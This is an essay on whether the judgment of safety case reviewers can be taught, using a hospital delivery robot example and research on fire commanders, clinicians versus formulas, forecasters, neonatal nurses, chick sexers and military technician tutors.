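# Can safety review expertise be taught, or does it come only from experience?

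## What a safety reviewer does and what it would mean to teach it

A safety reviewer decides whether to believe someone else's argument that something dangerous is safe enough to use. In many industries that argument takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for the particular use and setting it covers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, aviation, nuclear power, medicine and defence all use them now. Google DeepMind has published one for a frontier AI system, meaning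 one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

A reviewer is anyone who judges a safety case they did not write, such as a regulator, a customer, an outside consultant or a colleague from another department. Some reviewers are presumably better than others, and the question is whether teaching can produce their judgment or it comes only from years of reading real cases.

### A small safety case

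Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot in a hospital. Cut down to almost nothing, its safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: the robot is safe enough to carry medicines along the ward corridors, day and night.
- First supporting claim: the robot stops before it hits anyone in its path.
- Second supporting claim: if its sensor fails, the robot brakes to a halt within half a metre.
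- Evidence for the first supporting claim: a log of 2,000 trial runs in which a member of staff stepped in front of the robot, and it stopped every time.

A reviewer reads the log and notices that everyone in the trials was standing. The sensor scans at waist height, so the robot may not detect a patient who has fallen to the floor. This is a defeater, which means a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording such doubts. Its examples include this kind of defeater, a mismatch between what the evidence covers and what the claim asserts.

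Real cases are much bigger. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the work, some run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers may have to do "industrial archaeology" just to find the argument. But the robot example is enough to distinguish four things a reviewer does.

### Four tasks

**Checking that the argument follows.** Even if both supporting claims are true, the top claim doesn't follow, because they are about collisions and it is about safety in general. The argument needs the further premise that collisions are the only serious way this robot can hurt anyone, which the company has not stated. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a summary of one method for building and examining such cases, sets a strict standard. The supporting claims, together with any side-claim the step relies on, should logically entail the claim above them, and authors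 should flag any step that falls short. A reviewer can check whether the argument follows without any experience with robots. The *GSN Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021), which sets out a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, has reviewers look for circular reasoning and for claims with nothing supporting them, and suggests that software could run some of those checks.

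**Weighing the evidence.** Two thousand clean runs sounds like a lot. If the runs were independent of one another, they rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 670. A robot that meets 300 people a day could sit just inside that limit and still hit someone every two or three days. And that takes the trials at face value. One of the measures Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for a piece of evidence E and a claim C is

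log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Now suppose the robot is blind to people on the floor and otherwise perfect. The claim is false, and the trials would have come out exactly the same. Against that way of being wrong the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the 2,000 runs are worth nothing.

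Real cases seldom come with probabilities to put into the formula. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the Google DeepMind case by six outsiders, two of whom tried this kind of weighing. They valued having to look at the evidence from several angles, but they could not use the results directly. Much of a reviewer's task is duller, such as checking whether the log exists, whether it matches the case, and whether the trials used this version of the robot's software or the previous one.

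A safety reviewer also has to notice what is missing from a case. Suppose the robot breaks down one night in front of a fire door. Both supporting claims can be true and the ward is still in danger. The logic check revealed a hole in the argument, but it takes someone who knows hospitals to think of the fire door. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group rates this among the hardest parts of the work because it is open-ended, and holds that spotting an absence takes "extensive domain knowledge". A reviewer's knowledge can weaken an argument in two ways. It can rebut a claim outright, as when the reviewer remembers an incident report of a failure that supposedly never happened. It can also undercut the reasoning without disputing the facts. For example, a car doing 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit, but that doesn't follow if it is on a private road.

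Hawkins gives a simplified case for an insulin pump as an example. The developers list three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows a fourth, an allergic reaction to the materials, which nobody could have deduced from the other three. The reviewers of the DeepMind case wrote their own account of how the system might cause harm and compared it with the developer's, and they recommend that other reviewers do the same.

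**Deciding whether the whole justifies acceptance.** Some doubt always remains. *LLMs as Judges* uses a criterion from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, under which a certifying authority accepts a case that has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. The decision then depends largely on what counts as "major". Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter. They want every defeater refuted or openly listed as a residual risk, and every residual risk eliminated unless it is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts the remaining doubts by whether they concern the reasoning, the evidence, or conditions outside the developer's control.

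Acceptance can also be partial. The hospital might accept the robot for the day shift only, with a porter walking behind it. ASEMS allows such caveats and tells whoever grants them to ask how users will learn of the limit, how it will be enforced, and whether it creates new hazards. A reviewer can also fail by being too strict. Anyone can think of another exception to an argument that falls short of proof, so a reviewer who demands certainty will reject every system, safe or dangerous, and be of no use.

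The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group orders its review steps by difficulty, with the later ones needing more knowledge of the field. So whether safety review can be taught may have a different answer for each of the four tasks. A short course in logic might help a beginner a lot with the first task but not with the third.

### What "trainable" means

Judgment is trainable if instruction or designed practice brings a person to a given level of performance sooner than ordinary work would. If nothing shortens the years of real cases a person needs, judgment comes only through experience. Evidence that people review better after a course is therefore weak unless it includes a comparison with how much they would have improved in the same months on the job.

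If review can be taught, the number of competent reviewers can grow about as fast as people can build courses and find teachers. If reviewers can learn only from real cases, and need ten years of them, the experienced reviewers of 2036 will all be people who were already reviewing in 2026.

Hoffman and Feltovich (2010) found the same conflict in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*, a report for the US Air Force. The military wanted highly skilled people sooner, but research indicated that expertise takes up to ten years, including practice at tough tasks, which suggests that nobody can hurry it. Yet they also found demonstrations of people in complex military jobs reaching higher levels of skill faster. In every case, the trainers had recorded the knowledge and reasoning of the most experienced people and turned it into practice problems and scenarios.

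That resolves much of the conflict, because the learners still got experience, but someone had designed it. According to Hoffman and Feltovich, one reason mastery takes years is that people need practice at rare and difficult cases, and in ordinary work nobody controls when a rare case comes up. A trainee who works through forty old safety cases in six months, and learns after each one what was wrong with it, has had both experience and training. So "you need experience" and "you can train it" can both be partly true. It is still unclear whether designed cases are enough like real ones, and whether anyone is expert enough in safety review to know the right answers and design the cases.

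It also presupposes that experts can convey what they know. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Similarly, a veteran reviewer might feel that a list of hazards is too tidy well before she can say what bothers her. If much of reviewing relies on such knowledge, textbooks won't teach it. Apprenticeship might, since an apprentice does real work beside a more skilled person who sets tasks, demonstrates and corrects. And some of what looks tacit may be knowledge that nobody has written down yet.

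### Three ways to score a reviewer

None of this can be tested without some way of telling a good reviewer from a bad one, and there are three candidates.

The easiest way to assess a trainee is to give them and a panel of respected reviewers the same case and compare verdicts. This can be used for any case, including one where nobody knows the truth. The objection is that people may agree on poor answers, as Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) point out in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. In their own data, however, agreement was a good guide to accuracy. They had 20 students do hard sums in their heads and 12 experienced golfers putt at targets, and ranking people by how close they came to the group's consensus gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But people repeatedly find out whether they got a sum or a putt right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision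 Making*, describe the opposite case, an "expert" astrologer whose reasoning is consistent and perhaps eloquent but has no link to performance. Agreement among safety reviewers therefore cannot show whether their verdicts are accurate.

Testing reviewers on known flaws is harder to arrange and harder to game. Someone plants errors in a safety case, or finds an old case whose errors have since come to light, then counts how many the reviewer catches and how many false alarms she raises. Psychologists study chess skill in a similar way. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, 2006) describes giving players of different strengths the same positions from little-known master games and seeing who finds the best move.

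It is unclear whether a good score in the exercise carries over to real work. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) recounts a long dispute over a closely related question. In the Classical Method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and their scores decide how much weight each expert gets on the real question, whose answer nobody knows. Critics say a high score may show only a knack for stating probabilities. Defenders say this knack, knowing how sure to be, is what they want to measure, and that there is no reason to think it fails to transfer. The two sides still disagreed twenty-five years after the method appeared. In safety review, somebody also has to think of a flaw in order to plant it, so the exercise leaves out flaws that nobody anticipated.

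Major accidents are usually too rare for anyone to judge a reviewer by whether the systems she passed turned out to be safe, though everyone would like to. Suppose a tolerable system has one major accident in 10,000 years of operation, and a reviewer passes 20 systems in her career, each of which runs for ten years. If she is good, she can expect 0.02 accidents. A careless colleague who passes systems ten times as dangerous can expect 0.2, so he still has about a four in five chance of retiring without a major accident. The systems they reject never run as designed, so nobody learns whether those would have been safe. Rae and Alexander argue that the failure rates standards require of safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate, so the people estimating the risk never get outcome feedback, which means learning later whether a judgment was right. They also argue that experience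 does not build expertise without clear feedback.

Years of service is none of the three, though it often stands in for them. ASEMS calls for independent review, where necessary, by "Suitably Qualified and Experienced Persons". Rae and Alexander separate two meanings of "expert": someone whose judgment gets extra weight because of credentials and experience, and someone whose judgment is accurate. Time on the job reliably makes someone an expert in the first sense, but Ericsson found that most professionals reach an acceptable level of performance and stay there for the rest of their careers. Clinical psychologists' success with patients was unrelated to their years of experience, and general physicians got worse at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they had been out of training. Everyone in his review who reached the top of a field had a great deal of experience, often about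 ten years, but experience alone wasn't enough. None of these jobs is safety review, where it can be harder to learn from experience. A physician sees some of her patients again, while a reviewer whose systems almost never fail, whether or not she judged them well, has less to learn from and less reason to trust her years of experience.

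## Fire commanders, clinicians and forecasters: when experience makes judgment reliable

Years of experience seem to produce excellent judgment in some jobs, but in others experienced people do worse than a simple formula. Psychologists who had studied opposite kinds of job eventually agreed on much of what makes the difference. Their answer implies that experience improves judgment more in some parts of a safety reviewer's work than in others.

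### How fire commanders decide

The case for experience draws heavily on studies of firefighters. These studies helped to start naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers for the US Army about incidents that had challenged them. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. The researchers found 156 points in these accounts where the officer could have done something else.

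At more than 80% of the decision points, the fire officer saw the situation as typical of a familiar kind and knew what to do about it. The researchers found signs of anyone comparing options at fewer than 12%. They had expected officers to compare just two options at a time, and had thought even that a radical idea. The officers did not feel that they were making decisions.

These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps. The commander recognises the situation, which brings to mind a usual response and expectations about what should happen next. He imagines carrying out that response. If he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan, or drops it and considers the next most typical one. He acts once a plan looks workable, without looking for a better one.

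One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a road sign. He first thought of the standard harness, which straps on from the front. She was face down, so he imagined turning her over, but saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He then imagined strapping the harness on from behind and saw that it would strain her back. Next he considered the standard strap, but it had the same problem and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind. He did all this in less than a minute, considering each option in turn without comparing it with the others.

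The belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, so she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he should have used a rope.

The fireground study is better evidence about how experienced people decide than about how often they are right. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that they studied the process and did not score the decisions. They also relied on officers' memories and offered the model as a hypothesis. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

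Commanders can also recognize that something is wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did less than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the combination of heat, sound and the water's effect didn't match an ordinary house fire. Some of this knowledge is tacit. A roof with a fire underneath feels spongy, but every roof feels spongy to a beginner, and the researchers could not find a way to describe the difference.

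The same officers could be helpless when nothing was familiar. When a huge oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, the local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued, tried things that failed, and took the third day off to plan. One said "our heads were like stone". The fire burned for a week, and they controlled it largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what to do.

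A safety reviewer has weeks to decide, rather than the seconds a fire commander has, so she can list and compare options as well as relying on recognition. But all her experience may be with a different kind of case from the one she is reviewing.

### Clinicians against formulas

The case against experience is older. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as students' grades and patients' violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

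Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Each psychologist rated 861 patients. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a linear formula for each psychologist that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores. The formulas were fitted without using the correct diagnoses, yet 86% of them were more accurate than the psychologist they copied.

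This is possible because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same patient differently on Tuesday than on Monday, while the formula applies the psychologist's usual method every time. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two things. Leaving out one small term, it is

accuracy of the psychologist = G × Re × Rs

accuracy of the formula = G × Re

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the true diagnoses. Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses from the scores. G is how closely the psychologist's weighting of the scores matches that formula's, and Rs is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the psychologist's own formula. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46 and Rs was 0.77. The copy's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is 77% of that, about 0.24,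 plus a small contribution from insights that a linear formula can't express (the term left out above), which brings it to 0.28.

The gap between the typical psychologist and the typical copy is small, and both scores are low. A formula based on the patients' actual diagnoses reached 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Averaging all the psychologists' ratings gave 0.35, which is higher than the score of either the typical psychologist or the typical copy.

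Averaging may be more useful than a formula for safety review, because a formula needs many similar cases described by the same few numbers, while an organisation can get three people to review a safety case separately. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If none of the three knows how a hospital ward works at night, averaging their judgments won't supply that knowledge.

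Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas across 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did clearly better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. It didn't matter how experienced the clinicians were. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview, which is evidence against the idea that meeting the patient gives clinicians an advantage.

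The two traditions disagree partly because they judge experts by different standards. Researchers who study firefighters usually call someone an expert if colleagues regard that person as one of the best. Meehl's followers compare the expert with the best formula anyone can build from the same information. A clinician could easily be better than a novice but worse than the formula, and would then count as a success only in the first literature.

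### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) brought the two sides together. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein, of the fireground study, had spent much of his promoting reliance on experts' intuition. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

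Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If so, an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, which are observable signs reliably linked to what the expert is judging. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

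Burning buildings probably give off signs before they collapse, so a commander who has seen enough fires can learn them. Share prices offer no comparable signs. If public information could predict a share's future price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved, so a trader can't learn to predict prices even from thirty years of watching the market. A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain, as in poker, where good players still lose many hands.

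Clinicians' poor performance against formulas fits this account. People have difficulty finding weak cues and use them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein point out that no study in Meehl's tradition clearly showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. People usually find strong cues if they have enough experience and fast feedback.

Kahneman and Klein reject using an expert's confidence to judge whether she is right, because a trained recognition and a bad guess can feel exactly the same to her. Kahneman had learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate.

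People tend to feel sure when their information is coherent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. This should worry anyone who reads safety cases, because the people who write them work hard to make them coherent. Three tests that share one bad assumption will seem to support each other. Kahneman and Klein recommend ignoring the feeling of confidence and checking whether the person learned to judge in a setting that had valid cues and where she was told when she was wrong.

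Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if it tends to teach people the wrong lesson. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. Larrick and Feiler extend the term to feedback that is ambiguous or late, and describe a related problem in hiring. Managers find out how the people they hired turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have done, so they can't tell whether the qualities they look for matter.

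### Good at some parts of the job

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, had already suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different jobs. When he sorted the evidence by profession, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others, showed expertise. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Like Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau explained the difference partly by predictable outcomes and good feedback, and he added that it helps if the thing an expert is judging doesn't change.

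Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, which means being skilled at some parts of a job but having little or no skill at others, and they think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be very good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe a company, and much worse at detecting fraud. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, argued that experience may help auditors more with some components of a single judgment, such as choosing which cues to look at, than with others. Neither professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill stops. Kahneman and Klein treat this as a source of overconfidence, because someone who is rightly confident about most of the job becomes confident about the rest too.

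Years in practice are a poor guide to how well a physician performs. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 studies that measured physicians' knowledge or quality of care along with their age or time in practice. More than half suggested that performance fell as the years went up, according to Ling (2005), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a commentary for clinicians. The decline may come from outdated training rather than from treating patients, since medicine changes in the years after medical school. That problem could be worse for a reviewer in a field that changes faster than medicine. Among mental health clinicians, accuracy did rise with experience, but only slightly, according to *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, which pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians.

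A weakness of Kahneman and Klein's account is that it is easier to apply in hindsight. If experts do badly, one can always say that the cues must have been poor. Kahneman and Klein admit that the validity of an environment can be hard to determine in advance. To avoid circular reasoning, someone has to measure how predictive the cues are separately from how well the experts perform. Goldberg's Re does this by measuring how well anyone could predict the outcome from the scores, at least with a linear formula. But calculating Re takes hundreds of cases with known outcomes, which safety reviewers seldom have.

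### Forecasters

Weather forecasters have nearly ideal conditions for learning from experience. They make predictions every day from reliable cues, and by the next day they know whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Their skill still varies by task, and they predict temperature better than hail.

Political forecasters have much less chance to learn from experience. Philip Tetlock asked highly educated and experienced experts for long-range forecasts of political and economic events. About fifteen years after the project began, it was clear that the experts had been no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead, so the experts could not have learned to do it from experience.

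Training improved forecasts over shorter periods. Chang and colleagues (2016) reported on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, with questions about world events that the organisers could score fairly soon. Some forecasters received less than an hour of training in how to reason about probabilities, which improved their accuracy by 6 to 11% over untrained forecasters on a standard score for probability forecasts. The untrained forecasters were getting practice too, so the gain came on top of whatever practice alone had taught them.

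The gain is modest but remarkable for an hour's work. It also shows why nobody should dismiss a whole profession as unpredictable, since political forecasting seems teachable for events months away, even if it seems hopeless for events decades away. The organisers could learn this only because they wrote questions that had answers and then scored the forecasts.

### What experience can teach a reviewer

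Safety review is the kind of job that one would expect to be fractionated, since its four tasks offer very different cues and feedback.

Checking that the argument follows is the closest to chess, because everything the reviewer needs is on the page. Two careful people can usually settle in a few minutes whether the top claim about the hospital robot needs an unstated premise, without waiting for someone to get hurt. The cues are good and the feedback could be fast, but in ordinary work it often isn't, because a reviewer who overlooks a missing premise may be the last person to read the case closely, and then nobody tells her. For this task, a month of exercises with answers might well teach more than a year on the job.

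Feedback on weighing the evidence is more mixed. A reviewer who suspects that the robot can't detect people on the floor can ask the company to lay a dummy in the corridor, and have her answer by the afternoon. If she reviews a lot of brakes and later sees their maintenance records, she can learn which brake tests to believe. But she can't learn this way whether to believe a claim that the robot will kill someone less than once in a million years. Her skills may also be split, like the auditors'. Years of matching logs to software versions could make her excellent at it without teaching her to notice when a developer has quietly left out the trials that went badly.

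Experience probably matters most for noticing what is missing. The officer who escaped the burning house knew what should happen when water hits a fire, so he noticed when it didn't. Similarly, a reviewer who has worked with hospital robots expects a case to deal with fire doors, and notices when it doesn't. But she usually gets feedback on the hazards she found, because the developer has to respond to her report, and hears about the ones she missed only if something happens. If one reviewer finds five of the six serious hazards in a case and another finds five out of fifty, they have had the same feedback on the day they hand in their reports.

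A new kind of system makes this worse, because the reviewer's expectations come from older ones. The premortem, a technique of Klein's that he and Kahneman both like, may help. The members of a project team imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The rationale is that people produce more criticisms when they are told the failure is certain. A reviewer could learn in an afternoon to do the same with a safety case. More criticisms are not necessarily better ones, though, and someone who has never heard of fire doors could still fail to mention them.

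Reviewers get the worst feedback of all on whether to accept the system. The careful reviewer described earlier accepts 20 systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, so her chance of a clean record is about 98%. Her careless colleague accepts 20 systems, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and still has about an 82% chance of a clean record. A clean record is therefore only 1.2 times as likely for the careful reviewer as for the careless one. If an employer initially thought a new reviewer was equally likely to be careful or careless, then after 20 acceptances and no disasters the employer should be about 55% sure of having hired the careful one.

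The reviewer has no better evidence about her own judgment, but it will feel stronger than it is. She has said twenty times that a system was safe enough, and nothing has gone wrong. A careless reviewer will most likely have the same experience and draw the same conclusion from it. In Hogarth's terms this is a wicked environment, because a lack of feedback looks like success.

Lending has a milder version of the problem. Because few borrowers default, Kahneman and Klein think predicting who will is a poor task for human judgment and a good one for formulas, which have largely taken it over. Lenders can build these formulas from records of many similar loans, including plenty that went bad. Safety reviewers don't have that option, because a new type of hazardous system may have no record at all.

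### Near misses, inspections and colleagues

A veteran reviewer could fairly reply that she learns from near misses, inspections and colleagues who tell her she is wrong, as well as from disasters. She encounters these far more often, so if they count as feedback, she has much more to learn from than the number of disasters suggests.

Suppose that for every disaster there are 100 near misses, such as the robot stopping a hand's width from a patient. The careful reviewer's 20 systems would then produce about 2 near misses in total, and her careless colleague's about 20. Anyone could see that difference, and the colleague might see it early enough to change how he works.

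Near misses help only if they have the same causes as the disasters. If the robot often brushes against trolleys but a blocked fire door will eventually kill someone, a reviewer who counts trolley collisions will learn to look for the wrong hazard. People also have to report near misses, and a ward that reports every bump will look more dangerous than one that reports nothing. The reports then have to reach the reviewer, but they usually go to the hospital and the manufacturer, and she may be three jobs further on by the time there are enough to learn from. Part of the remedy is to send her the reports, because she can't learn from them if she never hears what became of the systems she accepted.

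Inspections give reviewers quicker feedback. An inspector can measure whether the robot stops within half a metre and tell the reviewer the same week if she was wrong to believe it would. This is good training in weighing evidence, but it helps less with noticing omissions, because inspectors mostly check what somebody has thought to put on the list.

Colleagues give the fastest feedback, but what a reviewer learns from it depends on the kind of challenge they raise. If a colleague asks what happens when the robot breaks down in front of a fire door, the reviewer can find out, and she will remember to ask next time. If the colleague just thinks the remaining risk is too high, there may be no way to tell who is right. She then learns what her colleagues will accept, which may not be safe.

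So the veteran's reply works fairly well for judging evidence and finding missing hazards, but only partly for deciding whether to accept a system. A reviewer can learn from near misses that she has been accepting systems that are far too dangerous. She can't easily learn from them whether a system's true risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3,000, and her decision may depend on that difference.

Reviewers can learn from each other's cases instead of each gathering all this experience alone. If 500 reviewers each accept 20 systems at the same 1 in 1,000 risk, they can expect ten disasters and about a thousand near misses between them, and each reviewer could study them all. Larrick and Feiler give medicine as the model. Students start with what thousands of earlier studies found, rather than working out treatments one patient at a time, and then practise on the wards while a more experienced doctor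 corrects them. Pilots similarly use simulators to practise for emergencies they may never meet in the air.

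## Nurses, chick sexers and technicians: training that replaced years of practice

Learning from other people's cases is harder when those people can't say what they know. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care units, which look after premature and very sick newborns, could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) asked the nurses how, they couldn't explain at first. According to Kahneman and Klein, the researchers then asked about particular babies and worked out which signs the nurses were relying on, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. In a few cases the sign was the reverse of what an infected adult would show, so years on an adult ward could have taught a nurse to look for the wrong signs.

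### How to interview someone who can't explain

The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a structured interviewing method that recovers the cues and strategies experts use. People are poor at explaining why they made a decision but can often remember what happened, so the interviewer asks about events and infers the reasons from them.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same technique to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a newborn's bowel. It kills 20 to 40% of the babies who get it, and its early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. She recruited 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts, with an average of ten years in intensive care, and five nurses with an average of two. Each interview took up to two hours:

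1. The nurse chose an incident in which she had suspected the disease and turned out to be right.
2. She and the interviewer drew a timeline and marked each point at which her view of the baby had changed.
3. The interviewer went back along the timeline and asked what she had noticed, suspected and thought at each point.
4. The interviewer then asked for a false alarm, and for a case in which she had missed the early signs.
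5. Afterwards the researchers counted how often each cue came up at each level of worry.

The timelines contained 117 changes of view, nearly four per incident. A swelling belly came up at 29% of the points where nurses were least worried and 45% of the points where they were one level more worried.

Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. Such a list doesn't help a beginner much, because most babies in intensive care show some of the early signs at some point. The experienced nurses checked each sign against the baby's own chart, and they knew what should appear next if the disease was developing. Militello condensed this into three rules that a new nurse can read in a minute. If a baby shows one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, the nurse should start looking for more. If two or more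 of them appear together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour, she should usually call a doctor, who may stop the feeds. If a late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured belly, she should call the doctor at once.

Militello's count describes what worried nurses notice, which may differ from what predicts the disease. The false alarms and missed cases could help separate the two, because a cue that appears as often in false alarms as in real cases does not help predict the disease. But her published count sorts cues by how worried the nurse was, not by whether the nurse was right. Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies. The interviews may also have shown what nurses know about the disease but not how many sick babies they would catch.

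Crandall and Gamblian checked the infection cues with nurses at a second hospital and built a course from them for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely through the profession. Its spread suggests that nurses found it useful, but is weak evidence that they caught infections sooner.

The same interview might work on the veteran reviewer who feels that a list of hazards is too tidy but can't say why. If asked about the last three cases that gave her this feeling, she might realise that in each one, every hazard on the list matched a test the developer had already run. A beginner could learn in an afternoon to check for that.

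### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, so they don't spend money feeding the males. Professional chick sexers can sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, by looking at a pinhead-sized bump on each chick for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that the sexers say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

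Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied vision, had tried on and off for almost twenty years to tell male chicks from female ones in a set of published photographs. He then met Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once Biederman knew where to look, the rule was simple: males have a rounded bump, and females have a pointed or flat one.

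Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether the rule could replace practice. They asked 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks to sort 18 photographs by sex. About half then spent a minute reading a page of instructions, and everyone sorted the same photographs again in a different order.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
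| Beginners who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professionals, averaging 24 years of work | 72% | (one attempt only) |

The instructed beginners came from one university and the others from another, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But they started at the same level, so it is hard to think of a difference that would explain so large a gap.

The beginners had not become professionals. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals normally squeeze a live chick gently to see how the bump changes shape. Opening up a chick without hurting it is also a skill. The minute of reading replaced much of the visual learning, the part that had seemed most mysterious. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while experts checked their work.

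The professional chick sexers estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy in about ten weeks and could generally reach their maximum, above 99%, in less than a year. They then spent a few years learning the rare types, which mattered because hatcheries penalized mistakes heavily. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 95% of the time would have lost money. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could have saved much of this time, because learners could have compared similar chicks side by side without waiting for them to hatch.

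### Technicians

The rarity of hard cases also slowed learning for the technicians who maintained the electronics of the US Air Force's F-15 fighters. They diagnosed faulty aircraft parts on a large test station, and the hardest part of the job was finding the fault when the station itself broke down. Alan Lesgold and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh built a computer tutor called Sherlock, which simulated the station, gave trainees one fault after another and offered hints when they got stuck. In an Air Force evaluation, trainees who had spent 20 to 25 hours on Sherlock could troubleshoot the station about as well as colleagues with four more years on the job. Those colleagues had learned other things in the four years too, but Sherlock gave trainees concentrated practice on the difficult breakdowns that were rare on the job.

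The US defence research agency DARPA later developed the Digital Tutor to teach new Navy recruits to run and repair ships' computer networks. The designers modelled it on how expert human tutors taught the subject one to one. Fletcher and Morrison, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, compared 12 sailors who had spent 16 weeks on the course with 12 graduates of the Navy's 35-week classroom course and 12 fleet technicians with about nine years of experience. The Digital Tutor's graduates were better at fixing faults than either of the other groups, though all three groups were small.

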